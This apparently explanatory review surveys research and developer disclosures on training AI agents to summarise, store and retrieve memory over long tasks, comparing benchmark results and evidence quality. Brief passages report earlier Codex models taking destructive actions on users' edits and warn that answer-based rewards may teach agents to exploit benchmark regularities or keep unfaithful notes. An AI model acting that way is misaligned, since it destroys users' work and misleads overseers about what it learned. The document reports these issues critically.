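Even in the most successful of these experiments, the model learns what to write in its summary but not when to write it. MEM1 and MemPO require a new memory at every step, and MemAgent requires one after every 5,000 tokens of text. In CompactionRL and RECAP, a token count triggers the summary, even if the agent is halfway through tracing an error. A trained agent can delay the summary by using fewer tokens, and CompactionRL's agent needed fewer compactions after reinforcement learning than before. But it can't choose to summarise early, just after finishing a subtask, when the details are easiest to discard. Context folding and AutoCompact's compaction tool are exceptions that leave at least part of the timing to the model.

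## Experiments that train agents to store and retrieve information

Unlike a summary in the prompt, notes stored outside the context window help only if the agent writes them, searches for them later and finds the right ones. But the store can hold far more than a prompt, and the model can have more control over what it saves and when.

### Editing a list of facts

*Memory-R1* (2025) trained a model to keep a list of facts from long conversations. As a conversation goes on, this memory manager adds, updates or deletes an entry, or leaves the list unchanged. A second model, the answer agent, later picks out the relevant entries to answer a question. In the paper's example, a user mentions adopting a dog and later another. An untrained manager treats the second statement as a contradiction, deletes the old entry and adds a new one, losing the record of the first dog. The trained manager updates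 the entry to cover both dogs.

*Memory-R1* bases its training signal on whether the final answers are correct, because labelling the right memory operation for every line of a conversation would be impractical. Training needed only 152 questions from LoCoMo, a collection of long conversations with questions about them, and the skill carried over to two other collections.

*Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) lists Memory-R1's results beside those of other systems built on the same 7B model. Memory-R1 had an F1 score of 43.1, compared with 34.6 for the best of four untrained systems and 40.7 for MemAgent, which keeps one running text instead of separate entries. But when a language model graded the answers, MemAgent scored 71.5 and Memory-R1 scored 61.5, so it isn't clear that separate entries work better than a running text.

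### Comparing edits to the same store

A memory store makes credit assignment harder, because an agent's early edits determine what it has to work with later. Suppose two attempts go through the same conversation, but only the first records, in session one, that the user is allergic to nuts. In session five, both make the same sensible edit. The first attempt ends with a reward of 0.8, and the second with 0.4 because it lacks the allergy record. GRPO then gives the identical edit an advantage of +1 in the first attempt and −1 in the second.

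Yan and colleagues call such comparisons unfair and say that they can bias the training signal. Mostly they make it noisier, since errors in the two directions tend to cancel over many attempts, but the noise can be large. Their remedy, LoGo-GRPO, picks some sessions at random, restores the store as it was just before each one, and has the model process that session several times. All the repeats start from the same store, so any difference in reward comes from the edits made in that session. The reward after session $t$ is

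$$r_t = \mathrm{F1}(M_t, Q_t) - \lambda\, C(M_t)$$

where $M_t$ is the store after the session, $Q_t$ is the set of questions whose evidence lies in that session, $C$ measures how far the store exceeds a size limit, and $\lambda$ is a weight, with 0.3 working best. GiGPO, described earlier, has to wait for two attempts to reach the same state by chance. LoGo-GRPO creates the shared state deliberately, which is easy here because the trainer only has to reload a list. The drawback is that a test straight after the session can't show whether an entry will survive later edits, so the trainer also keeps the ordinary comparison of whole attempts.

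Memory-R2 trains one model to act as both an extractor, which picks out facts from the conversation, and a manager, which edits the memory store. Training this model raised F1 on LoCoMo from 30.6 to 49.7 while the answering model's weights stayed fixed, which makes this one of the cleanest results in favour of trained memory. The released version, *Memory-R2 7B*, only manages the store, and any instruction-following model can answer questions from the store.

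Fairer credit assignment accounted for only a small part of the improvement, since the score with plain GRPO was still 46.6. The training schedule mattered much more. Yan and colleagues started with conversations of up to eight sessions, then raised the limit to 16 and 32. Without this progression, the score was 24.1, and the store lacked 46.5% of the evidence the questions required, compared with 6.7% for the full method.

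Training only the manager gave 45.3 and training only the extractor gave 28.3, which suggests that the model gained most from learning to edit the store. Yan and colleagues conclude that extraction suffers more when it is left untrained, but this is hard to reconcile with their figures. They also found that weighting each output equally, whatever its length, worked better than weighting each token equally (49.7 against 43.5). CompactionRL's results showed the opposite. One possible reason is that Memory-R2's two roles produce outputs of very different lengths, so weighting tokens equally would favour the role with longer outputs.

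In all of this work, the model reads conversations that have already taken place, so nothing it stores affects what the speakers say next. LoCoMo is also small, with two conversations for training and seven for testing, although training improved scores on three other benchmarks too.

### One model that acts and remembers

*Agentic Memory* (2026), by Yu, Yao and colleagues, describes AgeMem, in which a single model both does the task and manages its own memory. The model has six memory tools, which let it store, update, delete and retrieve long-term entries and summarise or filter its current context. Over three stages of training, it learns to store information, then to manage its context, and finally to coordinate the two on full tasks. The rewards depend on its use of memory as well as its success on the task. *Agentic Memory* reports better task performance and better memories across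 five benchmarks.

AgeMem shows that a model can learn to use memory tools when developers design a curriculum and rewards for them. It does not show whether an agent would learn to keep useful notes if the reward depended mainly on finishing the task.

### Four environments and a folder of files

Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, tested this without any special memory tools. Their agent keeps notes in ordinary files, which it writes, searches and reads with the same shell commands that coding agents use for other work. They built four environments, together called Coding Agent Memory Gym (CAMG):

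- In Shop, the agent makes six purchases in a simulated store. A later purchase depends on something from an earlier one, such as a preferred colour, but the environment clears the browser and the transcript after each purchase. A wrong purchase ends the episode.
- In Coding, it fixes a bug in a real software project, and hidden tests check the fix.
- In DeepResearch, it answers a question by searching a fixed collection of documents, and a judge model grades the answer.
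- In AutoResearch, it builds a machine-learning model for a given dataset and has to beat a fixed baseline on hidden data.

The agent gets a private folder for each episode. The folder remains when the context runs out, and the environment deletes it when the episode ends. Prompts can contain about 30,000 tokens, and the agent has 30 to 42 actions, depending on the environment.

When the context is nearly full, or a purchase in Shop is complete, the environment prompts the agent to update a checkpoint file called CONTINUATION.md, which can hold at most 8,192 bytes. Once the agent has done so, the environment removes the history and leaves only the instructions and the file's path. The agent has to open the file itself, because the new prompt doesn't include its contents. The agent chooses what to write in the checkpoint and may keep other notes in the folder at any time.

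The training method, CAMG-RL, uses PPO to train one model on all four environments at once, with a single attempt per task. A critic estimates one advantage for each response, whether the response acts on the task or on a file. Estimating an advantage for every token instead lowered the average success rate by 4.3 points. Training the 4B model took 12,800 episodes and just under 20 hours.

Almost all the reward comes from progress on the task. Small penalties for failing to write the compulsory checkpoint (0.1 in Coding and 0.02 in DeepResearch) give the agent some direct incentive to write it, but it has no direct incentive to write voluntary notes.

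### How the methods compare

Luo and colleagues trained CompactionRL and AgeMem on the same tasks, starting from the same model (Qwen3.5-4B) and for the same number of updates. The table gives success rates in percent on 128 test tasks per environment. Mem0 and Letta Code are memory systems added to the untrained model.

| Method | Shop | Coding | DeepResearch | AutoResearch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
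| Untrained model | 11.6 | 10.9 | 36.7 | 10.2 | 17.4 |
| Letta Code | 12.6 | 14.8 | 32.0 | 11.7 | 17.8 |
| Mem0 | 15.6 | 14.8 | 37.5 | 10.9 | 19.7 |
| AgeMem's tools, same training as CAMG-RL | 16.7 | 26.6 | 28.1 | 29.7 | 25.3 |
| AgeMem's tools, original training | 59.3 | 25.0 | 47.7 | 22.7 | 38.7 |
| CompactionRL | 97.5 | 19.5 | 50.8 | 24.2 | 48.0 |
| CAMG-RL | 97.1 | 26.6 | 55.5 | 38.3 | 54.4 |

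The untrained model used the same files and checkpoints as CAMG-RL, so the rise from 17.4% to 54.4% comes from training, not the harness. The Shop environment accounts for more than half of that rise. The average across the other three environments rose from 19.3% to 40.1%.

The 6.4-point lead over CompactionRL in the table is statistically significant, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 9.5 points. When Luo and colleagues trained each method five times, the average was 55.3%, compared with 47.1% for CompactionRL, with standard deviations of about three points.

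They attribute this lead to the information that CompactionRL's summaries lose, but that can only be part of the explanation. The biggest gap, 14.1 points, is in AutoResearch, where the context was replaced only 0.38 times per episode on average, so at least 62% of those episodes never lost any history. In Coding, AgeMem solved as many bugs as CAMG-RL even though its model had hardly used the memory tools in training, which also shows how much an agent can improve without better memory.

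### Why the memory tools went unused

With the same training as CAMG-RL, the model tried to use AgeMem's tools in only 53 of 261,941 responses. It formatted the call incorrectly in 49 of those, and only one call ran. The model never stored information, retrieved it and then used it. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the policy sometimes produces, and here there was almost no tool use to reinforce.

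Luo and colleagues suggest that the tools were too unfamiliar. Language models see many shell commands in their training text and code, but not AgeMem's six tools. To test this, they measured how unexpected each memory action was to the untrained model, as the average of $-\log p$ over its tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token. For retrieving information, the average was 0.08 with shell commands and 0.47 with AgeMem's tools. Over 20 tokens, that difference makes a call more than 2,000 times less probable. The gap was smaller for storing information (1.19 against 1.40) and smaller still for revising and removing entries, where it disappeared when the tools used the model's usual format for calls.

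In a more direct test, Luo and colleagues changed a single tool, training a variant of CAMG-RL that had to edit files through a Codex-style patch tool. Its average success fell to 48.6%. After training, 11.7% of its responses still had an invalid format, compared with only 0.6% over the whole of training with ordinary shell commands. Unfamiliar tools do seem to be an obstacle, at least for a model this small.

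Developers can overcome the obstacle by rewarding tool use directly. With AgeMem's original three stages and rewards, the same model averaged 38.7% and completed a store–retrieve–use sequence in 14.1% of episodes. The 25.3% figure comes from training with a reward for the task alone, which isn't how AgeMem's developers trained agents to use these tools.

### How often the agent uses its notes, and whether they help

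Under CAMG-RL, the share of episodes in which the model voluntarily stored, retrieved and used information rose from 8.0% in the first quarter of training to 20.9% in the last. These figures exclude the compulsory checkpoints. Almost four in five episodes in the last quarter still lacked this full sequence, but some of them didn't need it, since about a third of the test episodes never had their context replaced.

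The notes were probably concentrated in Shop, which made up a quarter of the training episodes. When Luo and colleagues limited the trained agent to the checkpoint file, its success in Shop fell from 97.1% to zero. An agent trained from the start with only the checkpoint file learned to put everything there, but averaged 41.8%, less than CompactionRL. Files seem to do better than summaries only if the agent can keep extra notes.

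To test whether the content of the files matters, Luo and colleagues paused test episodes just after the first context replacement. They then continued each episode with the files intact, with the files emptied, and with the files filled with text of the same length from a different task in the same environment. Everything else stayed the same. Emptying the files cut success by 14.1 points on average, and by 29.4 in Shop, while substituting the wrong content cut it by 11.5 points. This is much stronger evidence than the swap of summarisers in *CompactionRL*, because success fell in all four environments. It shows that the trained agent relies on what it has saved, but it doesn't show that the untrained model would have saved less useful content.

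Much of the agent's progress also survives outside its notes, in the project files it has edited, which helps to explain why success fell by only 14 points. In one AutoResearch episode, the agent copied the template for its checkpoint without filling it in. After the context replacement, it found nothing useful in the checkpoint, so it looked through the folder and read its own half-finished script. It found that the script used the same data for training and validation, and fixed the error.

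Another experiment excluded every response that accessed a memory file from the policy's loss, but left the rewards and the critic's training unchanged. Average success fell to 21.1%, so the agent kept only about a tenth of CAMG-RL's gain. By comparison, agents in *CompactionRL* kept about 70% of the gain on SWE-bench Verified when their summaries were excluded from the loss.

The drop probably overstates the value of learning to take good notes, because the excluded responses included the compulsory checkpoints. If an agent doesn't write a valid checkpoint, the environment prompts it again, and each failure uses up one of its actions. An agent that never learns this procedure can run out of actions before it can use what it has learned about the task. The AgeMem comparison supports this reading, since that agent barely tried to use its memory tools in training and still averaged 25.3%. By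 contrast, the larger models in *CompactionRL* could already write summaries on request fairly well.

The agent had its context replaced at least once in 94 of the 128 Coding test episodes, and in all 94 it wrote its checkpoint and read it back. It solved 12 of those tasks, compared with 22 of the other 34. Harder bugs take longer, which explains at least some of the difference. Luo and colleagues conclude that memory was already working fully and that the remaining problems were wrong fixes and too few actions. But the agent can read back a checkpoint that lacks information it needs, and this can lead to a wrong fix.

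### Transfer, and the limits of the evidence

The trained models also did better on benchmarks outside CAMG. On SWE-bench Verified, the 4B model improved from 7.6% to 15.8% and a 9B model from 14.8% to 27.6%. An untrained 122B model scored 22.0%, less than the trained 9B model. In the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite, the 4B model went from no medals to one and the 9B model from one to two, which could easily be chance.

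The comparison with larger models is imperfect because the untrained models worked from automatic summaries rather than files and had not practised similar tasks. The SWE-bench scores also reflect a restrictive set-up, since Qwen3-Coder solved more than half of the same problems in the tests by Lindenbauer and colleagues. None of the training projects appear in SWE-bench Verified, so the improvement does transfer to new software. It could still come mainly from better programming rather than better storage and retrieval, because the context was replaced less than once per problem on average and no test separated the two effects.

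The largest model trained with CAMG-RL had 9 billion parameters, so the results may also not hold for the far bigger models in commercial agents, which may find unfamiliar tools much easier. The files last for one episode, so the agent never has to maintain notes that are weeks old or sort out conflicting ones from different users. One research group, at the Chinese retailer JD.com, designed the environments and the method and reran all the baselines. Running AgeMem both ways was a useful safeguard, but the group may still have tuned its own method better than the baselines because it knew that method best.

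### Improving memory apart from the acting model

*AUTOMEM* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the acting model fixed and improves only its memory system. The agent plays three long computer games and keeps its maps, inventories and plans in files. Claude Opus 4.6 reads complete records of the games and rewrites the agent's harness, including its prompts and the layout of the memory files. In one case, a map file was filling up with thousands of duplicate coordinates, and Claude changed the format so that each location appeared once. A revision stays only if it raises the average score on a fixed set of games.

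Claude Opus 4.7 then selects good memory decisions from the agent's own games. A copy of the agent's model, Qwen2.5-32B, learns to imitate them through supervised training rather than reinforcement learning. The trained copy handles the files, and the original model makes the moves. The table shows the agent's percentage progress in each game.

| Version | Crafter | MiniHack | NetHack |
|---|---|---|---|
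| File memory with the first harness | 25.0 | 7.5 | 0.4 |
| Revised harness | 47.3 | 27.5 | 1.6 |
| Revised harness and trained memory model | 51.4 | 30.0 | 1.9 |

Between 80% and 89% of the improvement came from the harness. The gains from training are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, which are based on 5 to 40 episodes per game. If revisions were selected using the test games, the measured harness gains are somewhat too high.

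Wu, Zhu and colleagues see these results as evidence that memory management is a skill developers can improve independently. The harness gains show that better-organised memory can at least double an agent's score without changing its weights, although new prompts may also have improved its play directly. These gains support the view that the harness matters a great deal, but they provide little evidence about reinforcement learning, which AutoMem doesn't use. Memory-R2 similarly separates the memory model from the model that uses its notes. It got a large gain from reinforcement learning, but on conversations that a model only had to read.

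### Signals inside an untrained model

An agent's internal activations might contain a sign that it needs to look something up, even if it has never learned to act on it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, looked for such signals in Qwen3.5-9B. They collected 72,912 decision points from agents' attempts at 600 questions, and a language model labelled the points where the agent should compress its history or recall something no longer in its context. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict these labels from Qwen's activations just before it chose its next action, without changing Qwen's weights.

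The probe's AUROC is the probability that it ranks a random point where the agent needs to compress or recall above one where it doesn't, with 0.5 being chance. For compression, the probe scored 0.83, but context length and number of turns alone gave 0.75. The internal signal added much more for recall, where the probe scored 0.77 and length and turns alone gave 0.55. Most of the information was available from the task and the two latest rounds of interaction, which took up about a quarter of the full context.

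If an untrained model already contains this information, reinforcement learning may only have to connect it to an action the model can perform. That would fit the rapid learning with shell commands under CAMG-RL. But Wang and colleagues claim only that the signals predict a need for memory, not that the model uses them. The labels also come from another model's assessment of what the agent needed. Wang and colleagues built PaMER, which uses the compression signal to decide when to compress, and report that it used much less context while task performance stayed competitive. PaMER does not use the recall signal, for which the probe added most, to control retrieval.

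### Whether useful memories are also accurate

In *From Long Context to Selective Memory*, a survey of memory methods, Gou (2026) argues that training memory with rewards for final answers doesn't directly require a memory to be faithful to what happened, traceable to a source or respectful of privacy. These rewards may also teach the agent to exploit regularities in a benchmark. The policy gradient likewise reinforces accurate notes only where accuracy raises the chance of success.

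In one of CAMG-RL's successful episodes, for example, the agent had to buy cookies in the last of six Shop sessions. The instruction in its checkpoint was to search for a cake topper, which it had already bought in the previous session. The agent read the checkpoint but still bought the right cookies and received the full reward. Training on that episode would have given the mistaken checkpoint the same final reward as an accurate one. The mistake could matter in a longer project or to a person who relies on the notes.

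The experiments partly answer the objection. People can read notes kept in plain files, and the record of an episode shows when the agent wrote each one. This makes the agent's decisions traceable, but the facts in its notes may not be unless it also records where they came from. The test with substituted files shows that false or irrelevant content lowers success, so a task reward discourages errors, but only those that affect the result.

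Memory-R2 goes further by measuring how much of the required evidence is missing from the store. Training with LoGo-GRPO left 6.7% missing, compared with 10.2% for plain GRPO. This tests coverage, so an entry could pass and still misstate what the speaker said. Luo and colleagues also mention methods such as Fine-Mem, which ties memory rewards to supporting evidence, but CAMG-RL uses no such reward.

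It seems possible to reward accuracy more directly, because the trainer keeps the full history that the agent had when it wrote each note. A judge model could compare each note with that history and penalise unsupported claims. This would require more compute, and the agent might learn to write notes that score well but leave out uncertain leads that it will need later.

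## What developers disclose about training models for long tasks

The training experiments described so far used models of at most 106 billion parameters. Some commercial agents run on models about ten times that size. Outsiders can't inspect how developers trained those models, so they rely mostly on what the developers choose to publish to learn whether reinforcement learning taught the models to manage their memory. The most detailed account comes from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in agent.

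### How Cursor trains Composer to summarise

Cursor's agent runs on the company's own model, Composer. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion parameters, trained it further on code, and then applied reinforcement learning on a large set of coding tasks. The reinforcement learning ran in the same harness that customers use. Later in training, Cursor sampled hard tasks more often, judging difficulty by measures such as how many turns and how much reasoning earlier attempts took.

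Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, a Cursor post from March 2026, describe how the model handles a history that grows too long:

1. Composer works until its context reaches a fixed number of tokens.
2. The harness inserts a request to summarise the context. The request contains little more than "Please summarize the conversation".
3. The model reasons about what to keep and then writes the summary.
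4. The harness builds a new context from the summary and some stored state, such as the current plan, the remaining tasks and the number of earlier summaries. The model then carries on.

The harness triggers each summary, and the model determines almost all of its content. Cursor calls this self-summarization and first used it in Composer 1.5, the previous version.

During training, one attempt can consist of several stretches of work linked by summaries. Cursor applies the final reward to every token the model wrote during the attempt, which trains the model's summarizing as well as its coding. Cassano and Rush say that this favours useful summaries over those that lose critical information. The signal is still as indirect as the one Jiang and colleagues set out to supplement.

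Cursor samples a group of attempts at each task, much as GRPO does, but doesn't divide the advantages by the standard deviation, because the reward reflects coding style, communication and effort as well as correctness. Suppose all eight attempts at a task are correct, but one gets a reward of 0.98 instead of 1 because it took slightly longer. With the division, that attempt would have an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had been the group's only failure. Without it, the advantage is −0.0175. The summaries in an attempt share its advantage, so dividing would also penalise them heavily for a trivial difference.

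### What the 50% refers to

Cassano and Rush compared Composer's self-summarization with a baseline that uses a carefully tuned prompt to specify what a summary should preserve. The baseline's prompt is thousands of tokens long, with nearly a dozen sections, and produces compacted contexts that average more than 5,000 tokens, while Composer's own summaries average about 1,000. They tested both methods on hard software tasks, triggering summarization at 80,000 tokens and then at 40,000, which forces more frequent summaries. They report that self-summarization reduced "the error from compaction" by 50% relative to the baseline at both settings.

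"Error" most likely means the loss in score that compaction causes. If an agent solved 60% of tasks with its full history and 50% with the prompted baseline, halving the loss would bring it to 55%. If the baseline lost only two points, halving the loss would add one point. The percentage alone therefore isn't enough to work out how many more tasks the agent solved, and it doesn't mean that Composer failed half as often overall.

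Self-summarization also takes less computation than using a separate summarizing model, because the request comes at the end of the existing prompt and the provider can reuse the computation already done for that prompt.

The benchmark, CursorBench, is internal, with tasks from the real coding sessions of Cursor's engineers. This has some advantages, since public benchmarks can leak into training data and their tasks are often small and precisely described. The median CursorBench task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 for two versions of SWE-bench, and comes with a description of only 390 characters. But outsiders can't rerun the test, and Cursor chose the tasks, the harness and the baseline. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* repeats the claim that self-summarization reduces error compared with prompted compaction, but omits the 50% figure.

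Even if the figure is accurate, the trained system differs from the baseline in several ways. It has a different prompt and shorter summaries, and it has practised working from its own summaries. If the same trained Composer also did the coding in the baseline, the baseline could have been at a disadvantage because its long, structured summaries were unlike those Composer had trained with. To isolate the effect of training directly on the summaries, Cursor would have to train Composer with and without them in the loss, as in *CompactionRL*.

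Composer's general scores don't show whether self-summarization helped either. On CursorBench, Composer 1 scored 38.0%, Composer 1.5 scored 44.2% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. Cursor introduced self-summarization with Composer 1.5, so adding the technique can't explain the larger gain from Composer 1.5 to Composer 2, though further training with it might have contributed. Adding it could explain some of the gain from Composer 1 to Composer 1.5, but new versions of a model usually differ in other ways too.

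The report also addresses whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. During Composer 2's training, both its average score and its best score over several attempts rose. Cursor infers that training increased the range of problems the model could solve. This is a useful observation from a very large model, but it has the same weakness as the smaller experiments with repeated attempts.

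### Shorter summaries or longer ones

Cursor attributes brief summaries to training, while Li, Hou and colleagues found that CompactionRL made summaries longer and more detailed. These findings may not conflict, because their baselines differ.

Li, Hou and colleagues compared runs that used the same prompt. It asks for nine kinds of information and tells the model to preserve exact commands and error messages where they matter. Cursor compared Composer with a different system that had a much longer prompt. A model given a one-line request will probably write less than one given a dozen headings, regardless of training. To show that training shortened Composer's summaries, Cursor would need to use the same prompt before and after training and compare the summaries' length.

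The two figures may not cover the same material either. The 5,000 tokens are the baseline's whole compacted context, while the 1,000 are Composer's summary alone. Cursor's harness carries over the plan and remaining tasks separately, so the summary doesn't have to include them.

The reward could also have made a difference. CompactionRL rewards only the correctness of the result. Cursor subtracts a penalty for effort:

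$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here $x$ is a weighted sum of the tokens in the model's reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs and final message, plus the numbers of tool calls and turns. The constants $k$ and $q$ determine how the penalty curves. With $k=1$ and $q=0.5$, for example, raising $x$ from 0 to 3 adds 2 points to the penalty, and so does raising it from 8 to 15. The same extra effort therefore adds more to the penalty on a short task than on a long one, which lets the model keep working on hard problems. Cursor doesn't list summaries as a separate item in $x$, so it's unclear whether their length counts, and the company doesn't attribute their brevity to the penalty.

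Shorter summaries also leave more room for new work. If compaction triggers at 40,000 tokens and nothing else takes up space, a compacted context of 5,000 tokens leaves 35,000 for new work, and one of 1,000 leaves 39,000. With a trigger at 80,000, the percentage gain is about half as large. In RECAP, shorter summaries were also associated with better results. Whether training should lengthen or shorten summaries may therefore depend on what the prompt asks for and what else the agent can see.

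### Porting Doom in 170 turns

Cassano and Rush illustrate self-summarization with a Terminal-Bench 2.0 task called make-doom-for-mips. The agent gets the source code of the game Doom and must build a version for MIPS, a type of processor. A supplied JavaScript program, `vm.js`, imitates the processor and runs the game, which should write each frame as an image file. An early research version of Composer solved the task in 170 turns, reducing more than 100,000 tokens of history to about 1,000 along the way.

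They print one of the summaries, written while the game still didn't work. It includes the user's goal and the main discovery so far, which is that the simulated processor numbers its system calls differently from real MIPS Linux, so the standard C library won't work. The agent had therefore written its own small library. The summary also lists the compiler settings that fixed an immediate crash and includes a warning not to strip the symbol table from the finished program, because `vm.js` needs it to find where the program starts.

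Another entry records that the agent had changed `vm.js` because the game made it run out of memory. Without this entry, an agent might mistake the changed file for the user's original when testing. The summary also includes a note that the new memory code returns zero for invalid addresses, which could hide bugs.

According to the last section, no image has appeared. The program ran about 627 million instructions and then stopped in a routine that aborts after an error. The suggested next step is to find out what calls that routine. This summary is better than the poor ones that Li, Hou and colleagues describe, some of which listed unfinished tasks as finished.

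The example shows that a short summary can preserve the state of a complicated project, at least when the project's files also remain available. But Cassano and Rush chose the example, and they reported no matching run with the prompted baseline. The agent might also have solved the problem with its full history. More than 100,000 tokens could fit in the 256,000-token sequences that Cursor used in the last part of the model's further training on code, so the fixed trigger may have made the model summarize before it ran out of room.

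In May 2026, Cursor released Composer 2.5, built on the same Kimi checkpoint. Chowdhry (2026), in *Cursor*, reports that the company designed it for sustained work on long tasks. The news article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that it followed the published recipe for Composer 2.

### What "natively trained" leaves open

OpenAI made a similar claim four months before Cursor's post, in much less detail. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced the company's first model "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows through a process called compaction". Codex compacts the session each time it nears the context limit, until the model finishes the task. OpenAI says the model can work coherently over millions of tokens and worked on some tasks for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations.

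"Natively trained" could describe at least three procedures:

- The model learned to continue from compacted histories that something else had produced.
- It learned to write the summaries, perhaps by imitating good examples.
- It learned to write and use summaries together from a final reward, as Composer did.

In the first case the model has learned to cope with the harness's memory management, and in the other two it has learned part of the job itself. OpenAI doesn't specify in its announcement which of these it means, what the reward was, or whether this part of the training used reinforcement learning.

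GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 77.9% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 73.7% for GPT-5.1-Codex, and scored 58.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 52.8%. These scores don't show how much compaction, or training the model for it, contributed. OpenAI ran the new model at its "extra high" reasoning setting and the old one at "high", the new model had other improvements, and compaction was on throughout.

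OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) repeats the sentence about native training. It gives more detail about reinforcement learning for a different problem, which was that earlier Codex models were prone to destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. OpenAI trained the new model alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits in place. A similarly detailed account of the compaction training would answer most of the open questions.

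Later, OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.4* called GPT-5.4 the company's "first mainline model trained to support compaction". This extends the claim from a specialised coding model to a general-purpose one, but the description of compaction doesn't explain the training.

The word "first" in both statements implies that OpenAI had not trained GPT-5.1-Codex or GPT-5.2, the previous mainline model, in this way. If a harness compacted the history for either model, the model had not been specifically trained for it. These two models are the closest examples in the developers' documents to a clear case of the harness alone managing memory.

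Outsiders also have trouble examining a compacted conversation. Fetch Rewards' *Experiment Report*, an outside company's test of GPT-5.4, describes how OpenAI's programming interface compacts a conversation once it passes a chosen threshold. The result is an encrypted item, so the customer can't read it to check for errors or replace one fact to see whether the agent's behaviour changes. In the test, the context grew to about 225,000 tokens, fell to about 160,000 and then grew again. Compaction removed less than a third of the context, whereas Composer's summary in the Doom example replaced about 99% of the history it covered.

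### MiniMax trains across many harnesses

The Chinese developer MiniMax comes closer to Cursor in explaining its method. Its February 2026 post, *Forge*, describes the system that trained its M2.5 model. MiniMax reports that when context is managed only while customers use the model, the model performs worse because its history never suddenly changed during training. MiniMax therefore made context management part of the reinforcement learning.

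The post calls context management an "explicit agent action", which suggests that the model controls it. *Deep Dive into MiniMax-M2* (2026), a reader's account of MiniMax's later technical report, also lists it among the policy's actions, with reasoning and tool calls. But MiniMax writes that the model learns to anticipate context-management operations, which would make more sense if the harness carried out at least some of them. The training may cover both arrangements, because Forge works with hundreds of harness types. Some are closed systems that send requests to the model and may compress or rewrite the history in any way.

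This variety matters for transfer because training with many ways of shortening a history is more likely to teach a general memory skill. Cursor trains and sells Composer in the same harness, so the model's memory skill doesn't need to work elsewhere. MiniMax reports consistent gains even with closed agents, but a direct test of transfer would use a harness and a method of shortening the history that were both absent from training.

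MiniMax's reward isn't limited to the final result either. It includes penalties for intermediate faults, such as errors in tool calls, and a reward for finishing quickly. The advantage at step $t$ counts only the rewards from that step on:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{p=t}^{T}\big(r_p^{\text{speed}} + r_p^{\text{perf}}\big) - B$$

where $B$ is a baseline. A penalty for a badly formed tool call at step 5 therefore affects the first five steps but not a summary written at step 20. The result at the end still counts towards every step, so this formula does little to separate a good summary from a bad one.

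Long tasks also cause a scheduling problem. If the trainer uses whichever attempts finish first, the early batches consist mostly of short, easy tasks. If it waits for every attempt in order, one slow task leaves processors idle. Forge lets the trainer take finished attempts only from a window at the front of the queue. With 1,000 attempts in progress and a window of 300, the trainer can use attempt 250 as soon as it finishes, but attempt 400 has to wait until the window reaches it. This keeps long attempts in the training data in roughly their original proportion.

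MiniMax provides less evidence of better memory than detail about the method. It reports that M2.5 scored 76.3% "with context management" on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions. That score alone doesn't separate the effect of the training from the effect of having context management switched on.

The technical report *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) adds that a later version, M2.7, can edit its own harness. If a model rewrites the harness code that trims its history, it becomes harder to say whether the model or the harness manages the memory.

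### From CompactionRL to GLM-5.2

Li, Hou and colleagues state in the abstract of the research paper *CompactionRL* that their method became part of the reinforcement learning for GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Three of the five researchers did the work as interns at Z.ai. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, also lists reinforcement learning with compaction among the techniques behind GLM-5.2 and its successor, GLM-5.3.

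This is the best-supported case in one respect, because the paper includes controlled comparisons. Those comparisons used two smaller models, so they make it plausible that the method helped GLM-5.2 but don't measure how much.

Z.ai's page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, emphasizes a one-million-token context window as the basis for long tasks. GPT-5.4 has a window of the same size. Both developers trained their models for compaction anyway, which suggests that they expect some tasks to exceed these windows or want to avoid the cost of filling them.

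### The disclosures compared

| Model | Date of disclosure | What the developer says it trained | What the harness does | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Working across context windows through compaction, by an unstated method | Compacts near the context limit | Benchmark scores with compaction on, and internal runs of over 24 hours |
| MiniMax M2.5 | February 2026 | Context management as part of reinforcement learning | Varies, since training used hundreds of types of harness | A description of the method and a BrowseComp score |
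| Composer 2 | March 2026 | Actions and summaries, from the final reward | Triggers the summary at a fixed length and carries over plans and tasks | A 50% cut in compaction error on an internal benchmark, and the Doom example |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | Support for compaction, by an unstated method | Compacts at a threshold the customer can set | A statement in a developer guide |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Actions and summaries, through CompactionRL | Triggers the summary near the context limit, in the published method | Controlled experiments on two smaller models |
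| Nemotron 3 Super | Undated | Agent tasks in many environments | Connects the agent to tools and to programs that score its work | The scale of the training |

NVIDIA trained its open model Nemotron 3 Super for long tasks but makes no specific claim about memory. The training used 37 datasets, 21 programs to score the results, and about 1.2 million attempts. These figures don't show how many attempts, if any, outgrew the context window, so readers can't tell whether the model needed to learn to manage its memory. For agents that fail on long workflows, NVIDIA recommends training in a realistic environment with a reward for the whole attempt.

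Developers say the other models in the table all received some training related to context management. For Composer 2 and GLM-5.2, the disclosed method rewards the summaries themselves. It is unclear whether the method for the two OpenAI models does the same, and MiniMax's description is consistent with several arrangements. The table doesn't include Anthropic, Google, Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba, which also develop models for agents, but their absence is not evidence of how they train those models.

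### Why silence is weak evidence

The news article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists the training methods specific to GLM-5.2 as undisclosed, but the abstract of *CompactionRL* says that Z.ai trained the model to write summaries. Someone who read only the article could wrongly take the lack of disclosure to mean that the model had no such training.

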